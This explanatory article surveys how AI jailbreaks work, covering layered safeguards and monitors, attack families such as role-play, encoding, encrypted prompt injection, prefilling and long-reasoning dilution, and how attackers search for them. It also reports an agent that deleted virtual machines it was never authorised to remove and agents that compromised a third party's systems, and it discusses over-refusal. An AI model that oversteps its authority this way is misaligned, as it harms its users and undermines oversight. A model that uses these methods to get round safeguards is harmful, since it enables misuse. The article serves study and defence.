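# Jailbreaking AI models: how safeguards are bypassed, why testing before release misses some attacks, and whether the attacks carry over to agents

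## What is a jailbreak, and what does it have to get past?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses against misuse, including training that teaches the model to decline certain requests, separate programs that monitor conversations, and rules under which staff restrict or close accounts. A commercial chatbot will normally refuse a request for ransomware. If the user rewords the request, or hides it inside one that looks harmless, and the chatbot then produces working ransomware, the reworded or disguised request was a jailbreak.

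The word "jailbreak" comes from phones. After Apple released the iPhone in 2007, some owners broke the limits in its software so that they could install programs Apple had not approved, and they called this jailbreaking. (The term may be older, since Unix administrators can confine a program to one part of the file system, called a "jail", and people wrote tools to get out.) Unlike jailbreaking a phone, which makes a lasting change to its software, jailbreaking a chatbot usually changes nothing in the model, which runs on the developer's servers. The attack is in the text of a conversation, so a new conversation starts without it.

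Developers define the term slightly differently, and this affects how to read their test results. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) defines jailbreaks as prompting strategies that aim to get round safeguards of any sort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, uses a narrower definition for its jailbreak test, counting only prompts that get round the model's own training to refuse. OpenAI ran that test without the other safeguards it uses in production, so a prompt that succeeds in the test can still fail against the product. Some people also use the word for getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives it. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and leaves this use out of its scheme for grading jailbreaks.

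People who intend serious harm have taken an interest in jailbreaking. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in their work.

### What counts as prohibited

A safeguard has to separate harmful requests from legitimate ones, and in some fields nobody can do that cleanly. Finding a hole in a program, for example, is the first step towards both fixing it and breaking in. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four groups. Ransomware, malware and the sabotage of power or water systems are prohibited. Exploit development and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) are high-risk dual use. Professionals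 do this work every day and criminals do the same work without permission, so Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways of knowing who is asking. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools already find. Debugging and patching are benign.

No filter will classify every request correctly, so Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests the "safety margin". A jailbreak that only unlocks requests in this band gains very little. The drawback of the margin is over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a legitimate request. When Fable 5's filters block a request, a weaker Claude model handles it instead.

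Developers partly choose how much over-refusal to accept, and that level can change quickly. On OpenAI's test of whether its models avoid refusing harmless requests about advanced biology, GPT-5.4 scored 0.696, GPT-5.5 scored 0.917 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new family, scored 0.989. Over the same three models, the score for safe answers to the most dangerous biology prompts fell from 0.961 to 0.958 to 0.943. That is a small loss for a large gain in usefulness, but in a model with hundreds of millions of users, even a small loss could matter.

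### One request, layer by layer

GPT-5.6 is a good example because OpenAI described its safeguards in unusual detail. It is a family of three models, from most to least capable, Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but the first of these kept the same design for catching misuse, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Suppose a user with an ordinary account asks Sol to find several flaws in a company's live servers and chain them into a working break-in. OpenAI's policy forbids this, and Sol usually declines because of its refusal training. OpenAI showed the model many such requests, some synthetic and some from real traffic, and rewarded it for declining them. This layer is weak because the network that refuses also reads the attacker's text, so that text acts directly on the safeguard.

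If a jailbreak gets past that layer and Sol starts to compose an answer, the next layers are classifiers, separate models or small probes that judge whether an input, an output or the model's internal activity falls under a prohibition. One set monitors Sol's activations, the large arrays of numbers the network computes to produce each word. A classifier can learn which patterns in these numbers tend to come with harmful content. When such a pattern appears, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. Generation stops if it is, and otherwise the text resumes after a short delay. Monitoring activations is useful because even if an attacker disguises the wording of a request, the model still has to work out the harmful content to supply it. OpenAI trains new versions of these classifiers for each model, because the patterns differ, and uses them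 for Sol and Terra but not for Luna.

A two-tier monitor also scans the user's and the model's messages in every conversation. The first tier is fast and crude, and checks only whether the content touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. It should flag both a student's question about firewalls and a request for help breaking into a network. For Sol, several topic classifiers run in parallel, some of which use activations, and a flag from any one of them sends the material to the second tier.

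The answer then goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI has trained to work through a written taxonomy of threats, decide which entry (if any) the answer falls under, and block it if the entry is high-risk. It should find no matching entry for the student's answer, but it should classify the break-in as chained exploitation, which OpenAI blocks for anyone outside its programme for vetted security researchers. Vetted users get more help with this sort of work, but OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous categories.

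OpenAI separates identifying a message's topic from judging it to save money, because reasoning over every message would be expensive. Small classifiers with high recall, which catch nearly everything relevant but raise many false alarms, choose what the reasoning model sees. Even so, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some earlier launches. Anthropic uses a similar design, in which a probe on Claude's activations that takes very little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. Anthropic puts the extra compute at about 1%, but the two percentages measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

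Stacking layers helps only if they fail on different inputs. If the same disguise gets past the model, the topic classifier and the reasoner, the three layers protect no better than one. OpenAI says it trains its model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers for this reason, to "decorrelate" them. No layer catches everything. On OpenAI's own set of hard test cases, the whole monitor caught 94.8% of the biology material and 80.6% of the cyber material.

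The last layer is enforcement against individual users. An account that trips the monitors often enough may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, cut off its access to advanced biology or cyber help, or ban it. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can ban one person without cutting off everyone who uses the product. This layer works slowly and can't stop a first success, but someone who needs forty tries to find a working jailbreak leaves behind thirty-nine failures that can count against the account. With GPT-6 Astra, this layer also affects the first one, because the model itself refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

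### Attacks by users, attacks through content, and no attack at all

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the developer's safeguards. Two other failures are often called jailbreaks too, and both matter most for agents. An agent is a model that runs in a loop in which it plans, calls a tool such as a web browser or a command line, reads the result, and acts again.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who never talks to the model. They hide instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping it will follow these instead of the user's, which makes the user the victim. The attacker may want something quite ordinary, such as forwarding a document, so a filter that looks for dangerous subjects could easily miss the attack. OpenAI calls attacks through third-party content "indirect" prompt injection. It also recognises a "direct" form, in which users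 themselves try to override the developer's instructions, and this comes close to jailbreaking. The subject is easier to follow if "prompt injection" means only the indirect form. An attack can also be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, as when a third party hides a jailbreak in a web page.

AI models sometimes cause harm without an attacker tricking them. While monitoring its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI recorded a case in which a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol could not find them where it looked, so it picked machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. In a more serious incident, at the AI company Hugging Face, agents taking a test of hacking skill compromised a third party's systems, according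 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI now treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to harm, with a separate monitor for each. The monitor for unauthorised actions checks whether an agent's reasoning and actions go beyond what the user wanted, so a jailbroken model doing exactly what its user wants could pass.

### Why a reusable attack is worth more than a bad answer

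A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a small set of them. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited requests in a domain without being redesigned for each one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on leading models, Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information, and contrasts it with a one-off case of a model saying something toxic.

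The distinction matters because serious misuse takes many exchanges. Somebody trying to make a pathogen or break into a bank will hit problems, ask questions, get partial answers and try again. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes "dozens to hundreds of iterated turns", and argues that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model's work gets worse and the attacker's effort rises exponentially. In biology too, OpenAI worries more about sustained troubleshooting than about a single response that slips past one layer of safeguards.

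Long projects get exponentially harder to finish with narrow jailbreaks only if failed attempts have consequences, such as an account ban. Suppose a project needs fifty exchanges that the safeguards ought to block, and the attacker's improvised tricks work nine times in ten, independently each time. The chance of getting through all fifty without a failure is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half of one percent, so if a few failures lead to a ban, long projects become very hard to finish. If failures have no consequences, the attacker can keep retrying and needs only about 56 attempts on average, and the main obstacle is the work of inventing new tricks. A dependable universal jailbreak removes both obstacles, because the attacker writes it once and it rarely fails.

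Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks uses the same reasoning. Breadth is one of its four scores, because a broader technique is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack. Assessors can still raise the grade of a narrow jailbreak if a single answer is dangerous by itself, for example because it reveals an unknown, critical flaw in widely used software. OpenAI has also shifted slightly towards taking narrow jailbreaks into account. In July it was "comparatively less concerned" with task-specific jailbreaks in cybersecurity. By September, with a far more capable model to protect, it still put reusable attacks first but also tracked narrow ones that unlock an important step towards severe harm.

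### Success rates and levels of access

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of prohibited requests, for which it obtains the prohibited help. These two rates can differ widely. If each attempt works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred tries. A success rate therefore means little unless the number of attempts is also given. Definitions of success vary too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI counted how many tasks on CyberGym, a benchmark of software-security problems, an attacker could complete over hundreds of tool calls with every safeguard running, rather than counting rude or forbidden sentences. This stricter test also reflects capability loss, the drop in the quality of a model's work while it is under a jailbreak. An attack that gets past every filter but leaves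 the model unable to write working code is of little use to the attacker.

Results also depend on what the attacker can see. An attacker with black-box access sees only what any user sees, which is an answer or a block. Grey-box access adds some internal signals. Developers give it to outsiders for red-teaming, which means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6, it could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) and the exact wording of the policy, and could see in real time how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI went further. It supplied "helpful-only" versions of its models, with certain guardrails removed, and turned off selected safeguards so that the institute could probe the others one at a time. An ordinary user may take much longer to find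 a jailbreak that a team finds this way, or may never think of it.

White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. They can run the model on their own machine, with no monitor and no account to lose, and retrain it until it no longer refuses. This is much closer to what iPhone owners did than anything typed into a chat window. Davies reports far less progress in defending models against attackers with white-box access. These attackers' work can also matter to people who run closed models, because attacks sometimes transfer, meaning that an attack developed on one model or in one setting works on another.

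## What kinds of jailbreak are there, and why does each work?

In a review of research since 2022, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 116 distinct jailbreak attacks. Most are variations on a few tricks, such as using role-play, disguising the wording or spreading a request over several messages. They work because models learn to refuse through training, and that training leaves gaps. The best-known accounts of where the gaps are come from three papers published in 2023 and 2024. Those papers studied much weaker models than today's, and later work has corrected parts of them, but researchers still use their ideas to explain new attacks.

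### Why refusal training leaves gaps

Developers first train a chatbot's network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further by rewarding it for following instructions and for declining certain requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two faults in this process.

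Researchers called one reason jailbreaks work "competing objectives". A prompt can make a model's training to refuse conflict with its training to follow instructions and continue text plausibly. In one test, they told GPT-4 to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase and then deal with a harmful request. An instruction about style is harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is very unlikely to come after an enthusiastic opening. GPT-4 complied with seven of 32 harmful requests (22%), compared with one (3%) when asked directly. When the required opening was "Hello!", it complied with only two (6%), so the wording of the opening mattered. These counts are too small to be strong evidence by themselves, but a companion test points the same way. Rules that banned the usual phrases of refusal produced eight harmful answers, and the opposite rules produced none.

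The other fault is "mismatched generalisation". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model gains abilities it hasn't been trained to use safely. GPT-4 had learned Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, and it answered some harmful requests written in Base64 that it refused in English. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand the Base64 requests, which protected it from this attack. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix the problem and that a safeguard has to be about as capable as the model it protects; for example, a filter that can't read Base64 can't block harmful requests written in it.

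Researchers still start from these two ideas. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them by looking at which kinds of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies mismatched generalisation to combined attacks, on the theory that a model trained to resist two tricks separately may never have been trained on them together. Wei and colleagues' results already suggested this. Their best combination succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% to Anthropic's Claude v1.3, although none of its component attacks succeeded on more than 50% alone. An attacker who could choose any of 28 attacks for each request could get either model to answer all 32 requests.

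### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, studied which parts of an answer refusal training affects. They compared the raw pretrained versions of two small open-weight models, Llama-2 and Gemma, with versions trained to refuse. They fed both versions of each model the same harmful answers token by token, and at each position measured how far apart their next-token predictions were using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)). Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the trained and raw versions give to token t, and the sum is over all possible next tokens. D is zero where training has not changed the predictions. D was high for the first few tokens of the answer and much lower after that.

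A model can look safe after learning little more than how to begin a refusal. The base Llama-2 model, which has no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the test requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced that to 2.1%, because text that opens with an apology rarely goes on to give instructions. When models trained to refuse were instead given the start of a harmful answer, their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

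Qi and colleagues think ordinary training produces this shortcut by default. People who write example answers for training don't start explaining a crime and then stop to refuse. When training instead scores the model's own answers, a model that always opens with a refusal never starts a harmful answer, so it gets no practice at recovering from one.

Later work accepts this finding but interprets it more narrowly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state still registers harm deep into a harmful answer, and that this signal becomes very clear if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the model's turn. So the signal persists, but its influence on the words the model produces fades. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current refusal training as shallow, relying on Qi and colleagues for this claim. Its method makes the model write an assessment and then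 a decision before it answers, which moves the effect of the training from the opening words to the assessment.

### A direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied a model's internal activations, which at any moment can be treated as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions. They averaged the activations over a set of harmful instructions and subtracted the average over a set of harmless ones. The result is an arrow, r, pointing from "harmless" to "harmful".

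They then altered the activations while the model ran. To erase the arrow r, they replaced each activation x with x − (x·r̂)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This removes only the component of x along r. All 13 of the open chat models they tried then stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding r instead made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Only someone with the weights can alter activations directly, but the same researchers showed that text can also suppress the refusal signal, using certain strings of characters added to the end of a request.

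The control that Arditi and colleagues found is real, but a single direction is too simple a description of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of unanswerable questions and of tasks the model can't do. Many of these directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean identical. Yet pushing the model along any of them raised refusals by about the same amount, on both harmful and harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

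*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 work that found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) finds the same separation in two open-weight models and suggests that some jailbreaks exploit it. If so, a classifier that monitors activations for harm could still detect it after the refusal has failed, which supports the design OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted.

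### What changes when the model reasons first

All three accounts began with models that answer immediately. Most leading models now write out a chain of thought first, and the decision to refuse can happen there. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) sampled five chains of thought per prompt from each of four open-weight models, then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed much more often than answers that shared only a prompt, so the chain helped determine the outcome. In one small model, the first sentence of the chain could decide whether the model refused. It complied almost every time after one opening and refused every time after another with nearly the same meaning.

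Researchers disagree about whether the refusal arrow still works on these models. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that erasing it was less reliable than in older models and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tasks by 5–30%. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered a small reasoning model's activations and reversed only 39% of refusals when its original chain of thought stayed in place. Steering reversed 70% with the chain removed, and 94% when the model wrote a new chain under steering. By contrast, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, raised harmful compliance in Qwen3-14B from 11% to 91% by erasing the arrow. The teams used different models and tests, which may explain some of the gap. All of them worked on open-weight models, because only the developer of a closed model can run these experiments on it.

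### The families at a glance

The table lists each family of jailbreaks with the explanation that fits it best and the safeguard it mainly bypasses. Real attacks often combine several families.

| Family | Explanation that fits best | Safeguard it mainly gets past |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and false context | Competing objectives | Refusal training, and any monitor that takes the user's story at face value |
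| Encoding, translation, encryption | Mismatched generalisation | Filters that read text |
| Splitting a task | None: each part is acceptable by itself | Monitors that judge one request at a time |
| Gradual escalation | Competing objectives | Refusal training, and monitors that judge one message at a time |
| Many examples in a long context | Competing objectives | Refusal training |
| Prefilling | Dependence on the first few words | Refusal training |
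| Long benign reasoning | A weakened refusal signal | Refusal training |
| Images and audio | Mismatched generalisation | Refusal training and text-only filters |
| Optimised strings | Dependence on the first few words, and a suppressed refusal signal | Refusal training |

To illustrate the first three kinds of jailbreak, suppose a bakery runs a chatbot that knows the recipe for its lemon cake. The owner has told the chatbot never to reveal the recipe, so it declines when a user asks for it directly.

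### Role-play and false context

Some jailbreaks work by making a model's instructions compete. Suppose a bakery's chatbot has been told to keep the lemon cake recipe secret. One customer says she is the new pastry chef, the ovens are hot and the recipe card is missing, so the order to keep the secret competes with the instruction to help staff. Another asks for a short play in which a grandmother teaches a child to bake the cake, with every measurement in the dialogue, so the order competes with the instruction to write a good scene.

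*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) argues that refusal depends on which character the model is playing. The paper compared a model's internal direction for a compliant persona with its direction for refusal. If the persona directly cancelled the refusal signal, the cosine between the two would be close to −1. It was −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model, so the persona must suppress refusal less directly.

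Role-play dominated the early jailbreaks that users shared online. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a popular one called AIM worked for 75% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. They found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role-play. Claude also refused a harmless request wrapped in the same role-play, and other kinds of jailbreak still worked on it. Elaborate fiction also worked on some later models. DeepInception, which nests a request inside layers of story, succeeded 42% of the time when Mia and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from 2024.

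Lying about who is asking has kept working better than using an elaborate persona. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, a security research group, analysed prompt logs recovered from real attackers' machines. According to Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the logs, and most of the time the attacker had claimed to have permission and the model had complied. The logs cover only attackers whose machines could be examined, and these attackers may be less careful than others. The lie works because a request for penetration testing can read the same whether or not the network's owner has agreed to it. More refusal training can't teach a model to tell the difference, because that information isn't in the text, so developers have begun to check identity outside the conversation, as OpenAI does with its programme for vetted security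 researchers.

### Encoding, translation and encryption

A third customer writes the question about the lemon cake with every word spelled backwards, and asks for the reply to be spelled the same way. A filter that searches for "lemon" or "recipe" finds neither word in the question or the answer. If the owner's training examples were all in ordinary English, the chatbot may be able to read the question but not treat it as the one it must refuse.

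Base64, Morse code, invented ciphers and translation into a less common language work this way. The disguise works only if refusal training didn't cover it and the model can still undo it. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Base64 alone succeeded on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% of those to Claude v1.3. ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, mostly confused both models.

Some of these disguises still worked on the 2024 model that Mia and colleagues tested. A cipher attack succeeded 40% of the time. CodeChameleon, which scrambles the request and gives the model a function to unscramble it, succeeded 62% of the time. A simple defence that shows the model a few examples of refusing cut the cipher attack's success rate to zero, but only reduced CodeChameleon's to 46%. Developers can block one code at a time this way, but attackers can keep inventing new ones. A more general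 defence is to have a capable model decode and judge the text, or to monitor the activations of the model doing the decoding.

Encryption defeats the first of those answers. In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI described an attack it calls "Cryptographic Context Injection" in *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026). The attacker sends instructions encrypted with AES, a widely used cipher, together with the means of decrypting them. Language models can't decrypt AES just by reading it, as they can decode Base64, but a model that can run code can decrypt it with a short program. Filters that classify text don't run programs, so they can't read the instructions even though the key is included. The decrypted instructions then arrive as the output of the model's own code, which Adversa AI argues models trust more than a user's message. The attacker can also have the answer encrypted, so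 that a filter on the output can't read it either.

Adversa AI used this method on Google's Gemini to get restricted content, including material on building an incendiary weapon. It also attacked xAI's Grok indirectly, through a prompt injection on a web page that leaked the user's chat history when the user asked for a summary of the page. The company reported the problem to xAI on June 3 and could still reproduce the attack on August 19. The company said the success rate on Gemini had "fallen sharply" since June, but it could not tell whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) reports these findings without testing them independently. Adversa AI, which sells a defence against the attack, gave no success rates, so its report shows that the method worked on two live products in the summer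 of 2026 but not how often.

Even so, in the Gemini demonstration the model wrote the forbidden answer in plain language before encrypting it. A classifier that monitors activations could in principle catch the answer then, and so could a monitor that checks the code tool's inputs and outputs. Adversa AI recommends controls like the tool monitor, such as raising an alert when an agent reads untrusted content, runs code and then contacts an unfamiliar server.

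### Splitting a task into harmless parts

The most patient customer asks about the recipe indirectly. He first asks how much butter usually goes with a given weight of flour in a lemon cake. The next day he asks whether the bakery's cake is richer than most, and later what oven temperature suits a cake of that size. No single answer gives away the recipe, and he works out the rest at home.

An attacker can split a harmful task into questions that the model is right to answer, and the harm comes from combining the answers. The theories of failed refusal don't explain this, because no refusal has failed. Much of the work behind a cyberattack, such as scanning and debugging, falls into categories that Anthropic treats as low-risk or benign. An attacker can also spread the questions over several accounts, or over several companies' models, so that nobody else sees more than a fragment.

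In a cruder version, the attacker splits up sensitive words and the model puts them back together. This belongs with the disguises, since the full request still reaches the model. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the words to split, and the attack worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 59% of those to Claude v1.3.

The most informative measurement of splitting whole tasks comes from Mia and colleagues, who ran an attack called TRACE on a small agent. TRACE breaks a harmful goal into subtasks and adjusts them according to how the agent responds. The attack raised the share of unsafe plans from 26% to 91%, but the share of harmful final answers barely changed, at 11.5% with the attack and 13.5% without it. Someone checking only the final answers would have seen nothing unusual. The model was weak, so the result is little evidence of how the strongest agents of late 2026 would behave.

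Defending against splitting requires looking for patterns across a conversation, an account or a group of accounts, so enforcement against users matters more against this attack than refusal training. The attacker has to know enough to divide the problem into parts that look innocent, notice wrong answers and assemble the results. Novices who need the model because they lack that knowledge gain the least from splitting.

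### Gradual escalation

In gradual escalation, the attacker works up to a prohibited request. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a survey of jailbreaks, describes a conversation that opens with a request to explain a harmless concept and moves in small steps towards sensitive material, through questions that each look legitimate. By the time the request is plainly harmful, the model has already given a series of helpful answers, and another helpful answer is the most natural way for the text to continue.

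This resembles starting the model's answer for it, except that the model wrote the compliant opening itself. A monitor that judges each message separately will probably miss the drift, but one that reads the whole exchange, as Anthropic's stronger classifier does, has a better chance of catching it. *ShallowDefend* also addresses multi-turn conversations, and the assessment it forces before each answer gives the model another chance to refuse.

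Wei and colleagues left attacks over several rounds as an open question in 2023. There are few public figures on how often plain escalation succeeds against the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether these attacks have mostly been stopped or still often work.

### Many examples in a long context

Language models pick up patterns from the text in their prompts. A model shown a few English words with their French translations will translate the next word without being told to. An attacker can exploit this by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then putting the real question at the end. The model's tendency to continue the pattern then competes with its tendency to refuse. "Many-shot" jailbreaking uses a very large number of these examples, which became possible once models could take in book-length prompts.

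Attacks that use only a few examples had mixed results even in 2023. One succeeded on 53% of Wei and colleagues' requests to GPT-4 but on none of their requests to Claude v1.3. Another, known as ICA, had a success rate of only 2% on Llama-3.1-8B in tests by Mia and colleagues. A handful of examples therefore achieves little against a model with reasonable refusal training. Hundreds might still work, because the pattern grows stronger with every example, but measurements of that version on 2026 models are hard to find. An input classifier can easily detect hundreds of harmful questions and answers in plain text, so many-shot attacks probably also need a disguise to work against a product with several layers of safeguards.

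### Prefilling

Prefilling is the most direct test of Qi and colleagues' theory. The attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, because they control all the text that goes into it. Some companies have also offered prefilling through their programming interfaces for ordinary uses, such as starting an answer in a certain format. Anthropic did so for Claude in 2024.

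Prefilling still works on open-weight models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried more than 20 strategies and found prefilling consistently effective against every major open-weight model of the time. Some reasoning models resisted generic openings, perhaps because they could recover during the chain of thought, but openings tailored to the particular model still worked on them. This fits Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the first sentence of a chain of thought can decide the outcome.

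A company that runs its own model can block these attacks by not letting users write any part of the answer. For models that anyone can download, the defence has to be in the weights. Normal training doesn't give a model practice at recovering once it has started a harmful answer, so Qi and colleagues trained one on answers that start harmfully and then turn back to a refusal. It became more robust to prefilling, to optimised strings and to attackers who sample many answers and keep the worst. But an attacker with the weights can undo such training. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues retrained a version of Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples, and six small updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

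### Long benign reasoning

Zhao and colleagues exploit a model's reasoning by giving it a long, harmless puzzle to solve with a harmful request attached. Developers had hoped that reasoning would make models safer by giving them more opportunity to detect such requests. On 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94% on OpenAI's o4-mini, 100% on Grok 3 Mini and 94% on Claude 4 Sonnet. The best of three earlier attacks on reasoning models succeeded only 22% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet.

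Zhao and colleagues call the mechanism "refusal dilution". A model produces each token by drawing on all the text before it, giving some parts more weight than others. After thousands of tokens about a puzzle, the harmful request is a tiny part of that text. In Qwen3-14B, they kept the puzzle the same, cut the reasoning off at lengths between about 1,000 and 47,000 tokens, and measured the strength of the refusal signal. As the reasoning got longer, the signal weakened for harmful requests and stayed about the same for harmless ones. Attention moved from the request to the puzzle. Disabling the attention components involved in that shift affected refusals, which is better evidence of a cause than the correlation with length.

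This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that the chain of thought reinforces refusal. The difference is probably in what the reasoning is about. Reasoning about the request can include reasons to decline it, which the model then reads as it writes, while reasoning about a puzzle includes none and makes the request less prominent. The relevance of the reasoning may matter more than its length, which would explain why the attack's success rate on GPT-5-mini showed no clear trend as reasoning effort increased (72%, 76% and 68%).

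These are all 2025 models, so the high rates don't show how well the attack would work against the strongest models of late 2026. HarmBench also covers many kinds of harm, while the heaviest monitoring that OpenAI describes is for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In those fields, an attack that weakens the model's own refusal would still have to get past the classifiers, and the harmful answer they check would be in plain text.

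### Images and audio

Attackers have more ways to jailbreak models that accept pictures and sound. They can write a request inside an image, change its pixels in ways that a person wouldn't notice but that alter the model's behaviour, or speak the request in an emotional voice. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of these attacks, explains them with the same two faults that Wei and colleagues identified. Mismatched generalisation fits especially well, since a model may learn to read text in photographs without being trained to refuse requests that arrive that way.

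A filter that scans only typed text misses a request made through an image or audio. A monitor on the model's answer or activations is better able to catch it, because by then the content has the same form as any other answer. Mao and colleagues describe attacks through images and sound, but there is too little public evidence to say how often either gets past all the safeguards on a 2026 product.

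### Optimised strings of text

Some jailbreaks append a string of characters that looks like gibberish to a harmful request. A computer search chooses the characters to make the model likely to comply. The best-known method, GCG, uses the model's weights to guide the search. Such searches usually aim to make the model begin with a phrase of agreement, rather than produce a complete harmful answer. That is enough if refusal depends on the first few words. Arditi and colleagues showed that the string keeps the refusal signal inside the model from building up at the point where the answer begins.

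Arditi and colleagues reported that GCG succeeded on 34.5% of requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 79.5% of requests to a Qwen model of the same size. Mia and colleagues recorded no GCG successes in 50 requests to Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal training may have improved between the two Llama generations, though results like these also depend on how long the attacker runs the search. A filter can also learn to spot the gibberish that GCG produces, because ordinary users rarely type it.

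A search can also produce readable English prompts, as AutoDAN does by evolving them. AutoDAN succeeded 76% of the time on the same Llama model, the highest rate of the nine attacks that Mia and colleagues compared.

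## How are new jailbreaks found?

Almost all methods of finding jailbreaks repeat the same loop. An attacker, either a person or a program, tries a prompt, judges how close it came to working, and modifies the more promising attempts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) treat human attackers and three families of automated search as versions of this loop. Judging is often the hardest step. If every attempt ends in the same refusal, the attacker can't tell which prompts came closer to working, so a method's success depends heavily on what the attacker can learn from failed attempts.

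### Searching by hand

A skilled attacker can learn a lot from a refusal. Suppose an attacker asks the bakery chatbot for its lemon cake recipe, and it replies that it can't share house recipes. The rule may cover everything the bakery makes, so the attacker tests that guess by asking for the scone recipe. If the chatbot gives it, the rule is probably only about the lemon cake, and the attacker can keep asking about the cake but change the form of the request, for example by asking for a shopping list. Changing one thing at a time shows which change mattered. Chatbots can also answer the same prompt differently, so a careful attacker repeats each prompt before drawing a conclusion.

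Most people are less methodical than this. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, interviewed 28 people who were attacking chatbots in the weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, including professors, a penetration tester, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and one described "a sort of a trance state of trial and error". Few kept orderly records of their attempts, though many thought they should. Inie and colleagues still count this as a kind of hypothesis testing, in which people form and check ideas as they go and use experience to judge what is worth trying. Some practised on setups whose hidden instructions they had written, so they could check exactly which ones an attack had broken.

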